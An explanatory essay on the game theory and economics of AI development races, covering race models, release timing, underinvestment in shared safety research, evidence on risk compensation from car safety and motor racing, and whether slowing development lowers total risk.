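Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built the best-known model of the prize for being first. (A journal version followed in 2016.) It has no danger threshold. Instead, each team's precautions directly set the chance that its AI will cause a disaster. The race has four steps:

1. Each of n teams receives a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu).
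2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, builds AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

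The value of µ determines how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. If µ is 0.1, a team can overtake any rival by giving up slightly more than 0.1 of safety. If µ is 10, the most capable team will usually win whatever the others do.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, it now has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

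s × e/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

At full enmity, this danger comes entirely from the prize. The losing team gets nothing whether the winner succeeds or fails, so the winner's recklessness does the loser no extra harm. The race still hurts both teams. Each expects a payoff of 0.25 in equilibrium, but if both took full precautions, each would have an even chance of winning and would expect 0.5. If enmity were 0, both would take full precautions.

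*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies. In the model, the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

### Why information can add to the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also model teams that know their own capability, or everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give in each case.

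| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody has measured µ or enmity in AI development, so the comparisons between rows and columns mean more than the percentages themselves.

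The third row shows most clearly why information can be harmful. Two teams that don't know their capabilities take full precautions. But a team that learns its capability is low knows it will probably lose unless it cuts corners, so it has little to lose by cutting them. If both teams are weak, the winner will have taken few precautions.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is at its full level of 1. The trailing team can draw level by choosing a safety level 0.3 lower than the leader's, which is worthwhile unless it would leave that team with no safety at all. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and it then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

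This formula also supports the common counterargument that a leader has room to be careful. At full enmity, a leader takes full precautions if it is ahead by 1 or more. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough. But if leads are as short-lived as Redwood Research expects, a leader would have less room to be careful as its lead shrank.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only the weakest teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

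The information in this model is about capability, so the model does not show that developers should keep their safeguards secret. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They favour building trust because lower enmity makes every version of the race safer.

### Do more rivals make the race more dangerous?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) adds a danger threshold that nobody knows or can change. Each player chooses how much freedom to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology stronger in the contest, but if the least restricted technology exceeds the threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

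This is a weakest-link game, in which the players in the earlier example could cooperate fairly easily, but the prize makes cooperation harder. A player with tighter restrictions than the most reckless one gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions. All players therefore end up equally reckless, and the player that most wants to win determines which levels of restraint can last. If even a small advantage can decide the contest, every player removes all its restrictions, even if they all care far less about winning than about avoiding the catastrophe.

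Polborn finds that recklessness is greatest with two rivals and falls as more join. With more rivals, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to change who wins, but a player that loosens its restrictions still suffers from any catastrophe it causes. This result holds only if the prize is fairly small. If players value winning more than they fear the catastrophe, recklessness is no longer greatest with two rivals under his formula.

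A later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows a firm down, which reduces its chance of reaching AGI first. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

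In a simplified example, each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. A firm that goes 1% faster then raises its chance of winning by about 0.5% if it has one equal rival, and by about 0.8% if it has four, because more of its gain comes from rivals. The winner's chance of success is the share of its resources it spent on safety, and losing is worth nothing. Under these assumptions, two firms each spend 33% of their resources on speed, and five each spend 44%. Here a firm's lack of safety matters only if it wins. In Polborn's earlier model, a reckless player can cause the catastrophe without winning, so recklessness hurts it more.

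Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the first firm to reach it, doom would make every firm lose 200, and the chance of doom is 40%. The winner then expects 60 − 80 = −20. A firm that stays out while an equally unsafe rival wins expects −80. Each firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather win than let such a rival win.

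Dziuda gives the same explanation in the Harris School of Public Policy's (2026) account of the work, and it may help explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that these executives may sincerely want regulation, because shared limits would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

Giving each firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes doom less likely once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely if it is above. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues similarly found that more expensive compute can reduce safety. The researchers favour having fewer competitors and giving each enough support to work on both safety and capability. They also see merit in a public project that puts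 safety ahead of speed.

Assuming a fixed pool may exaggerate the conflict. Developers also use a great deal of compute to serve customers, and they could move some of that to safety research without slowing their capability research. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), this shift cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a less alarming assumption. However, the developer would have to give up some service to its customers, and a rival might win them.

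### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also affect how long developers test a product before release. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have a new AI technology and can release it now or in the next period. If a firm releases an unsafe technology, it pays for part of the harm and withdraws the technology. If it waits, it can run private tests. A firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market later, for instance because it has gained user data.

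Suppose two firms have technologies so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 20%, and private tests always reveal whether they are. A safe technology earns 100 per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 450 in liability. The table shows what each firm expects to earn over the two periods, depending on how much of the market an early firm keeps.

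| Market share kept by a lone early firm | Both wait | One releases early (early firm, late firm) | Both release early | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 each | 34 and 36 | 35 each | Both wait |
| 60% | 40 each | 38 and 32 | 35 each | Both wait, or both release |
| 70% | 40 each | 46 and 24 | 35 each | Both release |

In every row, the firms would do best if both waited. At 70%, each firm gains by releasing early, whatever the other does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait, but would release early if it expected the other to do so. Choi and colleagues attribute this case to "fear of missing out". A believable promise to wait could solve the problem at 60% but not at 70%.

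In this version of the model, firms are more likely to rush early when the technologies are more similar. If one technology is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms expect to compete later, which makes going first more valuable. This could be relevant to AI, where developers use many of the same methods.

Firms can also wait too long. Suppose a technology has a 24% chance of being unsafe, private tests catch 80% of unsafe technologies, and a firm that releases early alone keeps 55% of the market. If both firms release early, each expects to earn 22. If both wait, each expects 18.6, because a dangerous product sometimes gets past the tests. But if only one releases early, it expects 9.8, while the firm that waits and learns from the other's experience expects 34.2. So both wait, although both would earn more if they released early together.

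A delay that is too long for the firms may still be good for society. The firms in this example count only their liability, so if the harm to others is much larger, the public is better off when neither releases early. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. A surviving rival would learn nothing it could use from a trial that ended in an irreversible catastrophe, so the temptation to learn from others' trials applies mainly to smaller accidents.

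In Choi and colleagues' model, liability can correct a single firm's timing but doesn't remove the advantage of going first, so they see a case for direct regulation. Firms in the model can discover whether a technology is safe but cannot make it safer. The model therefore explains why a firm might cut its testing short, but not how much it would invest in raising the danger threshold.

### Who pays for findings that everyone can use?

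Developers can use some safety findings without paying for them, such as the results of a rival's trial or published research. For example, any developer can try the staged checking that Anthropic described in its work on filters.

A developer can benefit when its rivals use its safety research, whereas a company in an ordinary market has little reason to pay for an invention that its rivals will copy. Suppose three developers each have a dangerous system, and a new technique would lower the chance of a catastrophe from each system that uses it by 1 percentage point. A catastrophe from any system would cost each developer 200. If the inventor keeps the technique to itself, its expected loss falls by 2. If it shares the technique and the others adopt it, its expected loss falls by 6. If the technique costs 5 to develop, the inventor comes out ahead only by sharing it.

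Each developer would still prefer another to pay. If the technique cost 8, none of them would develop it alone, although it would be worth 18 to the three of them together and more to everyone else. They would have to share the cost or find someone else to pay.

The prize for being first can also discourage sharing. Suppose sharing the technique would save rivals so much time that the inventor's chance of winning a prize of 500 would fall by 1 percentage point, an expected loss of 5. Sharing would then be worth 6 − 5 = 1, less than the 2 from keeping the technique secret. If inventing it costs 5, the developer would not invent it at all.

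Rivals' ability to copy safety work for free is a weaker explanation for underinvestment when the work protects only one company. If a developer isolates its test environments or guards its model weights against theft, its rivals can copy the methods but get no direct use of the safeguards. A developer that neglects this work more likely does so because others would bear much of the harm or because the work would slow it down.

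### An experiment with a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

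Players who won or tied risked losing everything if they had chosen unsafe development. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. For example, a winner in the 60% treatment who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, also did not differ significantly from the others in the analysis of choices after the first round.

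The rules may explain part of this. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player who made one unsafe choice against a rival who made none would win the whole prize instead of half. Even in the 90% treatment, this player would have only a 10% chance of losing everything. Making one unsafe choice against such a rival was therefore a good bet at every level of risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what else might explain the choices. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponent's last move. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just done so.

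The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, players who were further ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated relationship was reversed. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and the results show associations, not causes.

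A setback in this experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test a shared danger threshold or the temptation to ignore harm to others. Every treatment included a rival and the same prize, so the results also cannot show how much competition added to the danger. They do suggest that reckless choices can spread between competitors, even when each bears their own risk.

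### What developers spend on safety

Direct data on safety spending are scarce. Anthropic published some in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 statement that proposes ways for the public to follow AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the main figure, which is that safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026.

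This is one company's estimate for one week, and compute is an incomplete measure of effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic said that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A safety team could therefore employ many researchers and still use little compute.

A small share can also be a large sum. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If we assume that half of this went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about $300 million.

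Staffing estimates also suggest that safety's share is low. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. She called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to the money spent on making systems more powerful, but described the underlying estimate as rough.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications instead. It uses a language model to classify each piece of research as safety or not from its title, and estimates how each company's safety share changes over time. Comparing companies is difficult because they publish in different ways. According to the paper, Google DeepMind's list of papers is not equivalent to the posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. Counting publications also misses security work and much of the work on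 a company's own products.

None of these figures alone shows that developers invest too little. Showing that would require estimates of how much danger another unit of safety work would remove and how much the same companies would spend on safety without rivals.

Companies in the same race handle safety differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade companies' practices, gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The grades measure practices, not spending, but they suggest that competition leaves companies some choice about how careful to be. If everyone's safety depends on the least careful company, however, the companies with failing grades would determine how safe everyone is.

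## Can better safety technology leave the world no safer?

Developers may not pay for enough safety work, but a government or a charity could pay for it instead. Even then, the world may end up no safer if developers respond by building or releasing more dangerous systems. Economists call this response risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. (Moral hazard is different. It means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss.)

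Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a new technique halves the danger at every level of capability. If the developer keeps the same system, the chance falls to 5%. If it moves to a system that would have had a 16% chance without the technique, the chance is 8%, and compensation has cancelled part of the benefit. If it moves to one that would have had a 20% chance, the danger is back at 10%, and an even riskier system would leave people in more danger than before.

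### What happened when cars became safer

The best-known evidence comes from driving. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers install seat belts, padded instrument panels, steering columns that absorb the force of a crash and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would be 20% higher without these features. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths (*The effects of automobile safety regulation*, 1975). He argued that people would have bought some of the features anyway, and that drivers took more risks in safer cars. In his data, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

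Other researchers soon disputed this. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to several studies in which seat belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced deaths. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes and linked the standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. It also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of Peltzman's result. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the direct benefit of the safety features was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no compensation.

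Careful drivers are more likely to buy safer cars, which makes the cars look safer than they are. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) tried to separate the effect of the car from that of the driver by following 1,307 drivers in Washington State over five years, some of whom switched to cars with airbags or antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

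That inference is weaker than it sounds. Of the 646 accidents in the sample, only 16 caused an evident injury or worse, too few to establish that airbags make no difference. And if drivers with airbags had become more reckless, they should have had more collisions, since airbags don't prevent collisions. The study found no significant increase.

The size of the effect is still in dispute. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) compare estimates of how far seat belts reduce deaths. Crash tests and police accident reports suggest a reduction of 40% to 60%. Studies of whole states, which include drivers who never crashed, suggest about 10%. The gap doesn't measure compensation, because careful drivers are also more likely to wear belts and the studies measure somewhat different things. Even a 10% reduction means that belts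 save lives.

Compensation is clearer in motor racing, where researchers can observe every crash and the drivers are all highly skilled. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. According to the New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, crashes became more common in Sobel and Nesbit's data but drivers were still less likely to be hurt, so the compensation was only partial. In Formula One, compensation may have been complete for a time. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the safety changes of 1963–73 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

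Protecting drivers can also endanger other people. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews, whom the rule did not protect.

### A model with one developer

The economist Philip Trammell set out the logic for AI in *Notes on risk compensation*. His model has a single developer, so any compensation in it comes from the developer's own preferences and not from a race. People outside the company do an amount of safety work S, and the developer then chooses a capability C. The probability that the system does not cause a catastrophe is

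exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If there is no catastrophe, the developer receives C + k. A catastrophe is worth 0, so k is the value the developer places on a world without the AI, compared with a catastrophe.

The developer maximises exp(−C/S) × (C + k). A small increase in capability raises the second factor by a proportion of 1/(C + k) for each unit and lowers the first by a proportion of 1/S. The developer stops when the two are equal:

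C + k = S, or C = S − k

The probability of survival is then exp(−1 + k/S). If S is less than k, the developer builds nothing and survival is certain.

Suppose k is 1. When safety work, S, rises from 2 to 4, the developer raises capability from 1 to 3. For any chance of survival people insist on, the danger threshold is the highest capability that meets it. This threshold is proportional to S, so it doubles. But capability triples, so the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%.

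| Safety work | Survival if k = 1 | Survival if k = 0 | Survival if k = −1 | Survival if k = 1 and capability cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37% | 14% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 37% | 29% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 37% | 32% | 69% |
| 30 | 38% | 37% | 36% | 90% |

The sign of k matters because it determines how much the developer has to lose. When k is positive, the developer prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe, so it holds back while the technology is very dangerous. Safety work then leads it to start taking risks. When k is 0, the developer has nothing to lose, and it accepts the same 63% chance of catastrophe however much safety work others do. When k is negative, it considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe, so it deploys even very dangerous systems, and safety work reduces the threat it poses. Safety work therefore backfires when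 k is positive, which Trammell considers the most typical case.

The developer is acting rationally in this model. With k at 1, raising safety work from 1 to 2 increases its expected payoff from 1 to 1.21, even though the chance of survival falls. Someone who values the existing world more, with k at 10, would see their expected payoff fall from 10 to 6.7.

Developers can also misjudge the danger. If a developer believes that others have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses a capability of C = 2S − k. When S is 2 and k is 1, it chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, which lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 22%.

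These results don't depend on the exact formula for survival. Trammell gives another example in which the probability of survival is 1 − C²/S. With k at 0, the developer then chooses a capability that keeps this probability at two-thirds, whatever S is. The results arise because safety work lets the developer have more capability for the same risk, which is like a cut in the price of capability. A shopper who finds that carrots have become cheaper will buy more carrots, but may or may not buy more potatoes. Similarly, the developer may or may not choose more safety when safety work makes capability less risky.

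The effect of outside safety work also depends on when it arrives. If the developer has already chosen its system and cannot change it, the work makes that system safer and nothing offsets the benefit. In practice, developers adjust after a delay, so safety work may reduce the danger for a while even if their later choices cancel the benefit.

### Why a limit on useful capability restores the benefit

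In the model, more capability is always worth more to the developer. The last column of the table drops this assumption and makes capability above 3 worth nothing, perhaps because it would cost more than it earned. Safety work still backfires at first, while the developer is increasing capability towards that limit. Once capability reaches 3, the developer has no reason to use extra safety to build more, and survival rises from 47% to 69% and then 90%.

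Trammell compares this with aviation. If each flight were still as risky as in the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements therefore made crashes more common by making flying worthwhile. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. The same reasoning may explain why compensation is stronger in racing than on ordinary roads, since going slightly faster may win a race but saves a commuter only a few minutes.

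So it matters whether fear of a catastrophe is holding AI developers back. One reader of Trammell's essay objected that it wasn't. If developers are already going as fast as they can, they have no restraint to give up, and safety work is simply good. The reader added that much safety research helps people agree on how dangerous a system is, so a lone developer who sees no danger is less likely to press ahead. Trammell replied that safety concerns were not yet constraining developers much, but could do so once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

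At least one developer has already given up wider sales to reduce a risk. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in the wrong hands. This was one company's response to the risk of misuse, so we can't infer from it how much other developers are holding back, or whether they are doing so out of concern about loss of control.

If compensation is likely, some kinds of safety work are better than others. Trammell suggests making moderately capable systems safer when developers are going to deploy them anyway, without making it equally attractive to deploy much more dangerous ones. He also suggests combining safety work with a cap on capability, which would act like the limit in the table, and correcting developers who underestimate the danger, for instance by testing their models.

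### What competition adds

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe used their safety-performance tradeoff model to study how rival developers compensate for better safety technology. According to Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version, developers with a given level of safety technology can have a safer system or a higher-performing one. A breakthrough lets them have more safety at the same performance, but it also lets them increase performance to beat their rivals, which can use up the whole safety benefit.

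In a simplified example, two equal developers compete for a fixed prize, and each chooses a performance level C up to a maximum of 10. A developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner's system avoids a disaster with probability exp(−C/S), as in Trammell's model, and a developer gets nothing if it loses or causes a disaster. When their performance is equal, a 1% increase raises a developer's chance of winning by about 0.5% and lowers the chance that its system is safe by about C/S percent. Each developer therefore stops at C = S/2, or at 10 if S/2 is higher.

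| Safety work | Performance each chooses | Chance of avoiding disaster | Chance if performance had stayed at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 61% | 61% |
| 12 | 6 | 61% | 72% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 82% |
| 40 | 10 | 78% | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | 96% |

Improving safety technology from 8 to 12, or even to 20, leaves the world no safer because the developers use the whole improvement to increase performance. Improving it to 40 helps because they reach their limit before using all of it. The developers offset safety improvements only because they are competing. The prize is fixed, so a developer without a rival would have no reason to increase performance.

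Safety work does the most good when developers are already at the limit, and Modeling Cooperation expects this of developers that care little about safety. In the example, developers that ignored the danger would choose 10 from the start, and raising safety work from 8 to 12 would increase the chance of avoiding disaster from 29% to 43%. Somewhat careful developers are safer to begin with, but they have more room to respond to a small improvement by taking more risk.

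Safety research may also raise the limit itself by helping developers build higher-performing systems. If it does, even developers that were at the limit will compensate somewhat, though Modeling Cooperation expects them to do so less than developers far below it.

In the full model, better safety technology can also increase danger overall, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and performance determines the winner in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation calls this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The more realistic concern in this model is that a safety breakthrough reduces danger much less than its inventors hoped.

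### When a small improvement tips the balance

A net increase in danger arises more easily in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models two states racing to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any risk.

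A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0, and losing is worth −e, where e is the enmity between them. In one example, e is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The states' choices depend on how likely a state's most powerful version is to cause a disaster when it deploys it:

- Above about 20%, neither state deploys its most powerful version, even if the one behind catches up.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state behind waits, but both deploy their most powerful versions if it catches up.
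- Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions whether they are ahead, behind or level.

(These are the choices in the safest equilibrium. The states may do worse. All of the figures also assume that neither state has yet reached the highest level of knowledge.)

Total danger jumps each time safety work moves the technology past one of these thresholds. Suppose a state uses a weak version with a 5% chance of disaster and would switch to a powerful version only if the powerful version's chance of disaster fell below 17%. If research lowers that chance from 20% to 15%, the state switches, and the danger it creates triples from 5% to 15%. If research lowers it to 4% instead, the state still switches, but the danger falls from 5% to 4%.

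Making the technology safer is more likely to reduce the danger when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they are already willing to deploy dangerous technology. Friendlier rivals hold back for longer, and a small safety improvement may persuade them to deploy. Even so, more enmity never makes the race safer in the model and often makes it more dangerous.

The sudden jumps result partly from how Stafford and colleagues set up their model. States in the model choose between a few distinct versions, so a tiny improvement can cause a large change in behaviour. If they could choose from a continuous range, as in the safety-performance tradeoff model, they would be more likely to respond gradually. But some real decisions are all or nothing. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had refrained from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial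 progress on safety could lead those powers to field the weapons while the risk of such mistakes was still substantial.

They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until the results can reduce the danger substantially, or make a less powerful technology safer so that states use it instead. They don't claim that sharing safety research is generally harmful. The advice would be hard to follow, because a researcher would need to know how close a rival was to deploying. If the rival was going to deploy anyway, keeping the research secret would only make the deployment more dangerous.

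### What if only careful developers use it?

Some advocates of regulation go further and claim that safety research without regulation increases the danger, even if nobody responds to better safety by taking more risk. They argue that safety measures take time and money, so when the measures are voluntary, only careful developers adopt them, and those developers fall behind. More capable models then attract more investment and help with further research, so a small gap grows until the most reckless developer leads.

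Whether this is right depends on how much the measures slow developers down. Suppose a careful and a reckless developer are equally likely to win a race, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 10% if the careful one wins and 40% if the reckless one does, so it is 25% overall. A new measure would cut the careful developer's 10% to 5%.

| Effect of the measure | Careful developer's chance of winning | Overall chance of disaster |
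|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts it | 50% | 25% |
| Only the careful developer adopts it, at no cost in speed | 50% | 22.5% |
| Only the careful developer adopts it, at a small cost | 45% | 24% |
| Only the careful developer adopts it, at a larger cost | 40% | 26% |
| Both adopt it, and it halves the danger from each | 50% | 12.5% |

The measure backfires only if it lowers the careful developer's chance of winning by more than about 7 percentage points. Adoption is voluntary, so a careful developer that understood this would refuse. The argument therefore holds only if careful developers also overlook the effect on the race, or adopt the measure because of pressure from their staff or the public.

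The risk also depends on whether the losing developer's system can cause a disaster. If either developer's system can cause one regardless of who wins, the chance that at least one does is 46% without the measure. That chance falls to 43% if only the careful developer adopts the measure, even if that developer cannot win.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026) found that developers of AI agents were more willing to act on a risk when it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users or a client's needs. They were more hesitant when a safety measure made the product less valuable or conflicted with their schedule. This was a particular problem for agents, because developers often made them safer by limiting the autonomy that made them useful. The study gives some support to the premise that measures with these drawbacks spread slowly without outside pressure, but it doesn't establish that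 the developers who adopt them fall behind.

Much safety research also makes precautions less burdensome, which helps careful developers keep up. Anthropic's newer filters, for example, need far less compute than the first version. This made careful developers that already used filters faster and gave reckless ones less reason to go without them. So the claim is plausible for burdensome measures that only some developers adopt, but it doesn't hold for safety research in general. Regulation could prevent the problem by requiring all developers to adopt such measures, but only once the measures exist.

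### What would show compensation in AI?

To find compensation in AI, researchers would need to know whether a safety improvement changed what a developer built or released, then compare the resulting danger with the danger if the developer had not responded. The first step is easier. For example, Anthropic's filters led to the public release of Claude Fable 5.

That doesn't show whether the release cancelled the benefit of the filters. If filters stop 99% of attempts at misuse but a public release leads to a hundred times as many attempts, the number that succeed is the same as before. If it leads to ten times as many, the number falls by 90%. The harm each success causes also matters, as do the benefits to ordinary users and defenders. A developer that knowingly accepts some danger in return for large benefits may be making a good decision, even if the world is no safer.

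Trammell suggests that training on human feedback was an earlier example, since it may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models. But this training also made models much more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to release them anyway. A better test would be a safeguard that arrived separately from any improvement in capability, like the rule changes in motor racing. Researchers would also have to wait long enough to see the response, since a developer may not change its behavior until its next model.

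In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players frequently chose unsafe development whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, with no significant difference. If people compensated strongly for lower risk, players should have chosen it more often at 60%. Taken at face value, the result suggests that lowering the risk of each unsafe choice would make the players safer. But a single unsafe choice was worth the risk at every level, so the players may have had little caution to give up, like developers already at the limit of performance.

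No one knows how much compensation occurs in real AI development. Trammell knew of no estimates when he wrote his essay, and he expects that compensation usually offsets only part of the safety gain, in part because it takes time. AI companies' release decisions may be the best place to look for it. If a developer releases a system whenever its estimated risk falls below a fixed limit, and always has a more capable system waiting, it will use each safety improvement to release more capable systems until the risk is back at the limit.

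## Does slowing down give safety time to catch up?

A developer that slows down gives safety researchers more time before the next, more dangerous system arrives. But people also spend longer exposed to the systems that already exist. Delay reduces the total danger only if the extra research time lowers it by more than the longer exposure raises it.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. It builds up over time, because each month gives the system more chances to cause a catastrophe. Step hazard is the danger of building a more capable system, whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each gain in capability, so during a pause only state hazard keeps building up.

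Hazards add up over time. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H), so 0.2 corresponds to 18%. Suppose the current system has a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and building its successor adds a step hazard of 0.2. Waiting a year before building it adds 0.12. If safety research achieves nothing in that year, the total rises from 0.2 to 0.32. If the research halves the step hazard, the total is 0.22, slightly worse than not waiting. If it removes three-quarters of the step hazard, the total falls to 0.17, so waiting lowers the overall risk.

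### Why faster progress could be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually makes humanity's long-term survival more likely. It starts with state hazard alone, assuming that this hazard depends only on how advanced technology is and that civilisation will eventually pass through every level of technology. The danger at each level is then the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at every level, and so halves the total danger.

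Stopping is the worst choice in this model. If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving for 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

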